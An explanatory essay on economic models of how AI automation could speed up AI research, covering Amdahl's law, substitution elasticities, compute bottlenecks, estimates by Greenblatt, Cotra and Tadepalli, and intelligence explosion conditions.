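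Amdahl's law also gives that figure of 9.2. Jones associates the law with σ = 0.5 while the table puts it at σ = 0, and both are right because the production function reduces to Amdahl's formula either when σ is 0.5 and hours are fixed or when σ is 0 and people move their hours. If people don't move their hours when σ is 0, output doesn't change, because the extra automated work is useless without more human work. For any σ below 1, moving hours multiplies the ceiling by 1/(1 − p), which accounts for one of the two factors of ten in Jones's figure of 225.

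Ten people don't make a decision ten times faster than one. A researcher who stops writing code and spends the time planning experiments avoids this problem by adding hours rather than people. But five times as many hours of planning may not produce plans that are five times as useful, and an engineer who is good at coding may have poor research taste.

People may also spend the freed time badly. Kwa mentions convenience, company policy and the fun of coding with AI as reasons why researchers might not do the work that helps research most. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to write code they would not have written by hand, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a new version of a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. For this reason, METR (2026), in a survey of how people use AI at work, asked separately how much faster they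 worked and how much more value they produced. The formula already accounts for extra work being worth less than earlier work, but not for people choosing the wrong work.

### Work that nothing else can replace

A single σ for all research leaves out large differences between activities. Automated work replaces scarce human work most easily where a computer can recognise a good result. Newman noted that AI can make up for poor judgment there by producing many attempts and keeping the best. For example, a laboratory that wants faster training code can try a thousand versions and time each one. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to replace some of the data that companies now collect from people, which would ease another bottleneck.

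Other work can't be replaced in this way. A large training run uses much of a company's computing power for a long time, and someone has to be accountable for starting it, for stopping it if something goes wrong and for what the finished model does. More code or more small experiments can give that person better information, but the person is still responsible. The same is true of decisions about what a model should be allowed to do.

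Even a little work of this kind lowers the figures in the table. Suppose one of every 100 hours goes to work that nothing can replace, and the formula applies to the other 99. With σ = 1 for those 99 hours, the uplift at s = 100 falls from 63 to 40, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 100. With σ = 0.5, the maximum uplift falls from 100 to 55.

But an accountable person has to approve each training run, however much progress the run includes. If faster research lets a company put twice as many improvements into its next model, the hour spent approving the run covers twice as much progress. Approvals therefore slow a company much less if it trains better models than if it trains more of them. This holds only if a better model doesn't need a proportionally longer review, and people may well want to examine a more capable model more carefully.

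### How large σ might be

The largest relevant measurement comes from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180 percent. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases rose by only 30 percent. According to the paper, this pattern is consistent with an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next.

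If σ were 0.25 in AI research and AI did 90 percent of the work, the formula would give an uplift of 6.0 at s = 10 and 15.4 at s = 100, with a ceiling of 21.5. That ceiling is about twice Amdahl's limit but far below the limit of 100 at σ = 0.5. These figures assume that people move to the remaining human work. Demirer and colleagues instead hold human effort at the later stages fixed, which they call a significant simplification. That assumption would lower the ceiling to 2.2.

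The estimate of σ also depends on their assumption that developers spent as much time as before on reviewing and releasing software. If developers spent more, the extra time explains part of the rise in releases, and σ must be lower than 0.25. If they spent less, σ must be higher. The rise in app releases may also understate how much the extra code helps research, because a researcher can learn from code that never reaches a customer.

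Kwa infers from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that σ between coding and other AI research work is at least 0.5. Recent economic models mostly assume values below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes this for the tasks in AI research, and Charles Jones and Tonetti assume it for tasks in the whole economy. Under this assumption, they find that automation speeds up economic growth remarkably slowly.

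A small speedup is weak evidence of which value of σ is right. If AI does 90 percent of the work twice as fast as people, the uplift is 1.82 at σ = 0 and 1.87 at σ = 1. A study would have to measure the uplift to within about 3 percent to distinguish Amdahl's law from the σ = 1 case, which has no ceiling. The difference would be obvious at s = 100, but by then a laboratory would already have the speedup that the evidence was meant to predict.

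The elasticity may also change as AI gets faster. A laboratory will probably make the easiest replacements first, such as replacing routine review with automatic tests. The remaining human work is then harder to replace, so σ would fall, and an estimate based on today's speedups would overstate the eventual uplift.

However, σ rises over time, because a laboratory can reorganise its research around whatever has become plentiful. AI Futures Project gives the example of switching to research that needs a lot of labor but little experiment compute, a change its model leaves out. One LessWrong commenter doubted that organisations could adapt fast enough to keep up with the current pace of AI development. If they can't, σ will be lower in the first months after a jump in AI's abilities than a few years later.

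## The view that computing power sets the pace

Even a very large labor uplift speeds up research only if researchers can test more ideas or better ones, and tests need chips and time. A team might want to know whether a language model learns faster if it trains on easy texts first. AI could design the comparison and write the code in minutes, but the team would still have to train two small models, perhaps after waiting for chips that other teams are using. On this view, experiment compute limits AI research more than any task left to people does, and automating the last of those tasks would not remove the limit.

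*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the idea furthest. Its equation for algorithmic progress is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, E is experiment compute, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to compute. Labor does not appear, so even a thousandfold labor uplift would change nothing. The paper makes this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the forecast. Other forecasters give labor some weight and disagree about how much.

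### Greenblatt's exponents

In the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's productivity gains, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rule of thumb:

research speedup = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Experiment compute is expressed as a multiple of its earlier level. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. Doubling labor alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. If compute stays the same, a tenfold labor uplift makes research 3.5 times as fast, and a 5.3-fold uplift makes it 2.5 times as fast.

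Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of capability progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If research goes 2.5 times as fast while training runs grow at the same rate as before, the overall pace doubles, because two thirds of 2.5 plus one third of 1 is 2.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. The difference is large.

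| Exponent on labor | Research speedup from a tenfold labor uplift | Labor uplift that doubles the pace of capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Anthropic seems to have assumed an even lower exponent. The company wrote in the system card for its model Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain the card mentions, doubling would take a 40-fold uplift, which implies an exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this and suspected that the fourfold figure did not measure labor uplift. He reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about an eightfold uplift to double progress.

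If research speed depends only on labor, Amdahl's law implies that research can go ten times faster only if at most 10 percent of the work is left to humans. Under Greenblatt's rule, effective labor must increase 66-fold to reach the same speed, which leaves at most 1.5 percent of the work to humans, unless the laboratory also gets more chips. The gap between automation and speed is wider still when AI helps with only part of the labor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering made overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

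### Cotra's calculation

Cotra applies this reasoning in reverse, starting from METR's finding that capability progress at Anthropic had about doubled and inferring the labor uplift that would explain it. Each step needs its own assumption.

| Quantity | Increase | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability progress | 2 times | The measured doubling is real, and AI caused most of it |
| Research speedup | 2 to 3 times | Training compute kept growing at its old rate |
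| Labor uplift when the faster pace began | 4 to 9 times | Labor and experiment compute matter equally, and only labor got a boost |
| Labor uplift by November 2026 | About 10 times | Ideas get harder to find, and the human workforce grows no faster than before |

Cotra's square-root rule amounts to an exponent of one half on labor. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the range for labor would be 3.5 to 7.4 instead of 4 to 9.

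The last step allows for diminishing returns, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Suppose that before AI helped, the research effort from labor and compute together had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. At 2.5 times that rate, researchers get through ten months' worth of ideas in four months, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.78 over that time. Hiring and new chips supply a factor of 1.26, and AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.41. Since effort grows only with the square root of labor, the labor uplift has to double, from 6.25 at the start to 12.5 after four months.

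After a full year it would have to reach 50. The yearly doubling is invented for this example, but Cotra's estimate does depend on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. Cotra counts several months, because other causes may have contributed when progress first sped up. The example also shows that if the uplift from AI stopped growing, progress would drift back towards its old pace.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, though it is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff report informally. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift requires automating at least 90 percent of the research. That threshold falls to 68 percent if the elasticity of substitution between automated and human tasks is 0.5 and people move to the remaining tasks.

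The assumption that only labor got a boost is the easiest to challenge. Under Greenblatt's rule, a tenfold labor uplift makes each additional chip 3.5 times as useful for research as before, so a laboratory has good reason to buy more. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have scaled up its research compute in proportion to the uplift. Counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from the 80 percent METR estimated to less than half. If experiment compute had risen to twice its earlier trend, a research speedup of 2.5 would require a labor uplift of about 3 under Cotra's rule, instead of 6.

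Whether those extra chips count as a separate cause depends on the purpose of the estimate. If Anthropic bought them because AI had made them more useful, AI indirectly caused the acceleration they contributed. But a government could have prevented that part of the acceleration by limiting research compute, and Tadepalli concludes that the finding favors such limits.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

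The two inputs to the production function from the previous section can also be labor and compute, instead of two kinds of task. The elasticity σ then measures how easily more research labor makes up for a shortage of experiment compute, for example by designing experiments carefully enough that one run can replace three. Greenblatt's rule is the case σ = 1. If σ is below 1, then with compute fixed, research has a maximum speed that no amount of labor can exceed.

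Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates this maximum in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* for several values of the elasticity of substitution, giving labor and compute equal weight. Economists' estimates of the elasticity for other kinds of production range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the research speedup to between 2 and 100 times. At the value Epoch AI had used, about 0.71, the limit is roughly 6 times. The table extends the calculation to particular uplifts, holding experiment compute fixed.

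| σ between labor and compute | Tenfold labor uplift | Hundredfold labor uplift | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of AI companies themselves. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method starts from the idea that a company buys the cheapest mix of labor and compute that gets its research done. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, the company should shift towards compute, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

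ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

With this equation, Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58, which means that labor easily replaces compute. But as leading models grow, informative experiments on them may have to grow too, so Whitfill and Wu also divided research compute by the compute companies used for training. This gives the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run. With this measure, they found σ = −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

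The two results differ because, relative to wages, computation became far cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budget on computation as it became cheaper, as they would if it could replace people. But leading models grew so much that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budget on experiments instead of replacing them with people, which suggests that they needed both experiments and people.

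The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. Once that estimate also accounts for training compute, wages and prices can explain only headcount. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

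The study rules out almost none of the values in the table, since its two estimates imply research speedups of 4.6 and 1 at a tenfold uplift. Greenblatt expects σ to be nearer to 1 than to the low estimates, at least while labor and compute change by less than a factor of 30. No company in the data had large amounts of AI labor, so σ may be different for AI that designs experiments differently than people do.

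Whitfill and Wu also find that if σ is above 1, AI that has taken over all the research could plausibly keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips. If σ is below 1, this would happen only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have started the same acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also models this feedback but leaves out the compute used for experiments, so its forecasts apply only if there are enough chips for experiments.

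### More researchers and faster researchers

Ten times as much labor at a laboratory could mean ten times as many researchers, or the same number of researchers working ten times as fast. Greenblatt thinks extra researchers help much less than an equal gain in speed. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up as much.

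In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains why adding researchers helps less than expanding a factory. A factory that doubles its staff, machines and materials can make twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have still discovered only one. Extra researchers are useful only if a laboratory can divide the work into different pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.

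In standard growth models, researchers duplicate some work, but enough of them can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead limits the useful amount of research to the amount of labor and compute available or the amount that current methods can coordinate, whichever is smaller. He calls those methods parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents as an example.

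Besides coordination, experiments are slowed by steps that have to happen in sequence. If a team needs five week-long training runs and must see each result before planning the next, the project takes five weeks. More chips would let the laboratory pursue several such projects at once, but according to Trammell, only technical advances such as faster chips would shorten each one. Researchers who thought ten times faster would still have to wait a week for each run, and it would feel like ten weeks to them.

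AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects that when AI takes over the research, many more researchers will be able to work together usefully, though not an unlimited number. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

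The long-run effect depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI labor, the usual forecasts are unaffected. If it improves more slowly than the labor supply but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress keeps accelerating, though less steeply. If it improves more slowly than that, automation could raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not estimate which case is most likely and writes that researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

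### Smaller experiments and better use of chips

Researchers who run these experiments also expect compute to be the main limit, but they see ways around part of that limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland also used, in which a company has 30 AI copies of every employee, each 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labor. The five thought AI progress might then go 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

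Greenblatt's rule implies that a 900-fold uplift would make research 42 times as fast and capability progress 28 times as fast, though Greenblatt does not trust the rule for uplifts that large. If the extra copies added nothing and only the speed of each copy mattered, the uplift would be 30 and capability progress would be about 4.7 times as fast as before, well inside the interviewees' range. The interviewees' answers are therefore easier to reconcile with the rule if adding researchers helps much less than making them faster.

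Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* later estimated that fully automating AI research would initially speed it up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Full automation would leave no work for people to do, so Amdahl's law would set no limit. The estimated speedup is still much smaller than the growth in labor, largely because of limited compute for experiments.

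The interviewees disagreed most about how much more progress researchers could get from a fixed number of chips. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labor would not produce an enormous speedup. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that researchers could find more of them by planning better. Some thought that avoiding subtle mistakes, such as running a good experiment on the wrong question, would save a lot of compute. Others pointed out that companies already test large runs at small scale and use their chips efficiently. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

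Small experiments are the most obvious way to save compute. The interviewees said that coding time, not chips, usually limits these experiments, so faster coding would allow many more. But some ideas work only at large scale. One researcher cited training models on human feedback, which may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it helps GPT-3, so a laboratory that tested it only on GPT-2 might have rejected it.

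Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines the related worry that if algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow, past progress came partly from that growth and will slow when compute stays fixed. In one of his invented examples, a new design saves 10 percent of the compute at small scale but makes large runs four times as efficient.

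Davidson thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their progress from one model to the next. Suppose a company's new model uses three times the compute of the old one, and the old algorithms would have needed ten times the old compute to match it. The new algorithms then look 3.3 times as efficient. Testing them with only the old amount of compute might show that they are 2.5 times as efficient, which would lower the estimate but not change the overall conclusion. But Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the comparison. His argument is also only about measurement, so it doesn't show that small experiments are any better at predicting large ones.

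If AI became better than people at predicting full-size results from small tests, compute would limit research less. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a factor for this effect. A constant factor does not change their results, but one that kept rising would ease the shortage of compute even if σ were close to zero.

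### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress becomes harder as the easy ideas run out, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In September 2026, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's November assessment of Anthropic counts against that last point, but a single doubling of the pace is compatible with the rest of his argument, because feedback can speed up progress without being strong enough to keep accelerating it.

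Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability* measures part of the same feedback and gets a much higher figure. It estimates how many times the effective supply of AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop can sustain itself only if this number is above 1, and the central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. But this assumes that experiments never run short of compute. If labor has Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute stays fixed, 1.07 becomes roughly 0.6, which is below the threshold but well above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Naam's estimate would suggest on the same scale. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could prove him wrong.

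So far, companies have supplied the growing resources that Naam says they need. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If experiment compute also quadrupled in a year, research would be 1.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule, even with no labor uplift, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The ceilings in the table assume fixed compute, so they apply to a laboratory that has stopped buying chips or that a government has barred from buying more.

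Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives the strongest evidence that larger training runs do not drive progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the total includes training after pretraining. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

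"Algorithms" here includes better training data as well as better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a leading model uses, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

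Kaplan's account narrows the gap between research speedup and the pace of capability progress. If algorithms supply 80 percent of progress instead of two thirds, research has to go only 2.25 times faster to double the overall pace, and the labor uplift needed under Greenblatt's rule falls from 5.3 to 4.4. Kaplan's account does much less to narrow the gap between labor uplift and research speedup, because Anthropic could have found those algorithms through clever ideas or many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

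## The view that the human remainder keeps shrinking

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for a fixed share of automated work. If AI does half of a laboratory's research, the research can go at most twice as fast, but a year later AI may do much more of the work, which would raise the limit. The limit is 1/(1 − p), where p is the automated share, so it doubles each time the share left to humans halves. Forecasters who take this view care less about today's limit than about how fast the human share is shrinking.

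Suppose people still do 50 percent of the research today, and this remainder halves every six months.

| Months from now | Human remainder | Limit under Amdahl's law | Speedup if s stays at 10 | Speedup if s starts at 10 and doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 25% | 4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 12.5% | 8 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 18 | 6.3% | 16 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| 24 | 3.1% | 32 | 7.8 | 26.8 |
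| 30 | 1.6% | 64 | 8.8 | 53.5 |
| 36 | 0.8% | 128 | 9.3 | 106.8 |

The limit on the speedup passes 10 after about 14 months and 100 after about 34 months. After five years it would exceed the 2,000-fold multiplier that AI 2027 assigns to artificial superintelligence. The automated share would seem to level off while the limit was rising fastest, from 64 to 128 in the last six months of the table.

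Shrinking the human share of the work can't keep speeding up research unless the AI also gets faster. If AI stays ten times as fast as a person, research never goes more than ten times faster, and further automation after the second year helps the laboratory little. If the AI also doubles its speed every six months, the speedup stays above four fifths of the limit set by the remaining human work.

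### How fast the remainder is falling

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so researchers have to estimate the remainder indirectly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Since 2023 the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days. The paper assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It also assumes that research hours thin out at a steady rate as tasks get longer, so that

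1 − p ∝ h^(−k)

where h is the time horizon and k measures how quickly the hours thin out. The lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite give k = 1.31, at which each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

Together, these figures imply that the remainder halves about every 3.3 months. The paper attributes only 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, the halving time would be 7.2 months, or between 5 and 18 months across the paper's range for k. Requiring more than 50 percent reliability would shorten the horizon but, on past evidence, would not change how fast it doubles. The assumption that METR's tasks resemble AI research is weaker, because those tasks have clear criteria for success and much of a researcher's work does not.

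Anthropic's internal figures suggest a slower fall. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the company's report that AI completed 1 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. If everything else counts as human, the remainder fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, and at that rate it would halve in about a year. But this counts a task as human even if AI did most of it under close supervision, and two measurements can't show whether the fall is steady.

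Whether either rate is fast enough depends on how quickly research gets harder. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate. If hiring kept progress steady, a laboratory that stopped hiring would need AI to supply the same growth in labor. Under Amdahl's law, the human remainder would have to halve about every ten months to keep progress from slowing. Halving every 7.2 months, as estimated, would speed progress up, while halving every year, as Anthropic's figures imply, would let it slow down. This calculation leaves out the growth in experiment compute, which also helped to keep progress steady.

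### Runaway growth while people still do some of the work

An intelligence explosion usually means AI progress that keeps accelerating because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability* finds that this could happen even if AI never took over all of the research.

In his model, a laboratory has a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips on which to run AI workers. Research tasks are complements, meaning that σ is below 1. Better AI technology, A, has two separate effects:

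1 − p = A^(−μ)

efficiency ∝ A^η

As the level of technology, A, rises, AI becomes more capable and more efficient. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of tasks, so the share left to humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, so raising it is like hiring more AI workers. The constants μ and η set how strongly capability and efficiency respond to better technology.

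If the laboratory had unlimited AI labor, the human tasks would still cap its research at

L / (1 − p)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. This is the ceiling from the elasticity formula. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, halving the remainder raises it almost sixfold.

Because discoveries get harder to find, progress keeps accelerating only if every doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles both the supply of AI labor and the human ceiling. In symbols, the conditions are

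λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how strongly progress responds to research effort.

More efficient AI cannot by itself keep progress from slowing, because the remaining human work puts a ceiling on the pace of research. Suppose each doubling of total research makes AI four times as efficient but automates only a tenth of the remaining human work. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling rises by 31 percent, but the next round of progress needs it to double. Progress slows because the added AI labor goes to tasks that already have enough of it. To avoid this, the remaining human work has to fall by more than 24 percent with each doubling of research at this σ, or by more than half under Amdahl's law.

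Greater AI capability is also not enough on its own. If a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for AI workers equivalent to 50 more, it can't do more than 150 researchers' worth of work, even if AI can do 99 percent of the tasks. Automating the last 1 percent would only divide the same AI workers among more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research shrinks the remainder by a factor of 2.5, which raises the ceiling about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings. That is well above the one doubling required, though the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. With the same inputs and σ = 0, the ceiling still rises by about 1.35 doublings, so Amdahl's law in its strictest form would not stop the acceleration. The figure for efficiency is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07.

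When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. In 37 percent, only capability grew fast enough. In 7 percent, only efficiency did, so the human remainder was the sole obstacle. Tadepalli warns that these percentages reflect the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs and are not the probability of an explosion. He still concludes that a government trying to slow AI progress could prioritize slowing efficiency gains over slowing capability gains.

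That conclusion depends on having enough chips for experiments and on the remainder continuing to shrink at the same proportional rate, however small it gets. But the model may understate what AI could do if its research taste were much better than any person's, because it treats better taste only as higher efficiency on one task.

### Models that start from full automation

Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with AI that can do all the research, so only the efficiency condition matters. Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation.

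When AI does the research, progress speeds up if each doubling of the AI's efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a laboratory whose only AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop it first.

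The measure r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. For computer vision, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Tadepalli's lower figure of 1.07 is based mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them, because the running cost determines how many AI workers a laboratory can afford.

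Software could improve dramatically even if progress slowed after full automation. According to Eth and Davidson, if software took a month to double when full automation began and r were 0.7, it would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

The two kinds of model differ most in how they treat the last few human tasks. If those tasks took five years to automate, a forecast that starts from full automation would put the explosion after those five years. In Tadepalli's model, the explosion could begin earlier if the human remainder was shrinking fast enough. Chan and colleagues treat hard-to-automate tasks as one of four possible obstacles, along with diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, and slow processes such as training runs. They think fast enough automation could overcome such tasks. But their support for this comes from a growth model, and they acknowledge that nobody has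 good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow research.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) test for self-sustaining acceleration by asking how much research effort each improvement in AI adds, without measuring the share of research that is automated.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmark results into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so one doubling of effort has produced about one doubling of efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating, those 4.5 points must in turn more than double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15 percent.

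Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only labor, and if labor supplies half of research effort, as in Cotra's calculation, the gain is only about 4 percent per point.

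However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity went from twice to four times its old level over the last four points, it rose 19 percent per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold. With that estimate and the same growth in effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their own 9 percent.

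### When one bottleneck replaces another

On the opposing view, AI keeps taking over tasks, but new bottlenecks appear about as fast as old ones disappear. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe one version in *When AI Builds AI* as an expanding pie, in which researchers repeatedly find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Research may still go very fast, but people remain central to it.

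New human work can keep the limit on the speedup low even if automation never slows down. Suppose people do 50 of every 100 hours of the original work, and every six months AI takes over half of what they do. If managing the larger volume of AI work adds 15 human hours each time, human time falls from 50 hours to 40, then 35, then 32.5, and never goes below 30. The limit therefore rises from 2 towards 3.3. Without the added work, it would reach 128 after three years.

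Managing AI agents already seems to be one such new kind of work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, comments on Anthropic's study of its own staff, which found that agents spent more time waiting for people than working. Hochstein connects this to research since the early 1980s, which found that automation changes the work people do and creates new kinds of work. He also points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If idle agents cost little, their waiting time is weak evidence of how much faster research could go.

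Cunningham and colleagues expect successive bottlenecks to produce growth spurts. They imagine an AI system whose computing cost is the sum of two processes, only one of which AI can help to improve:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This is Amdahl's law applied to computation instead of working hours. If each process accounts for half the computation, perfecting one only doubles efficiency. Progress speeds up while AI improves the easier process, then stalls until AI can improve the other. They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

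A series of such spurts could add up to steady growth. Chip design has had a feedback loop for decades, because better chips run better design tools. Yet the industry has needed more and more researchers to maintain its rate of progress. Chan and colleagues mention the same loop but argue that AI may differ because it can replace people in a growing share of the work. If it does, each advance speeds up more of the research than the last one did. The comparison with chips counts against an explosion only if people keep finding new work that AI cannot do.

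### The hardest tasks

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four ascending levels: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that evidence of progress there may come only shortly before full automation. The growth models depend on the human remainder continuing to shrink at these levels too.

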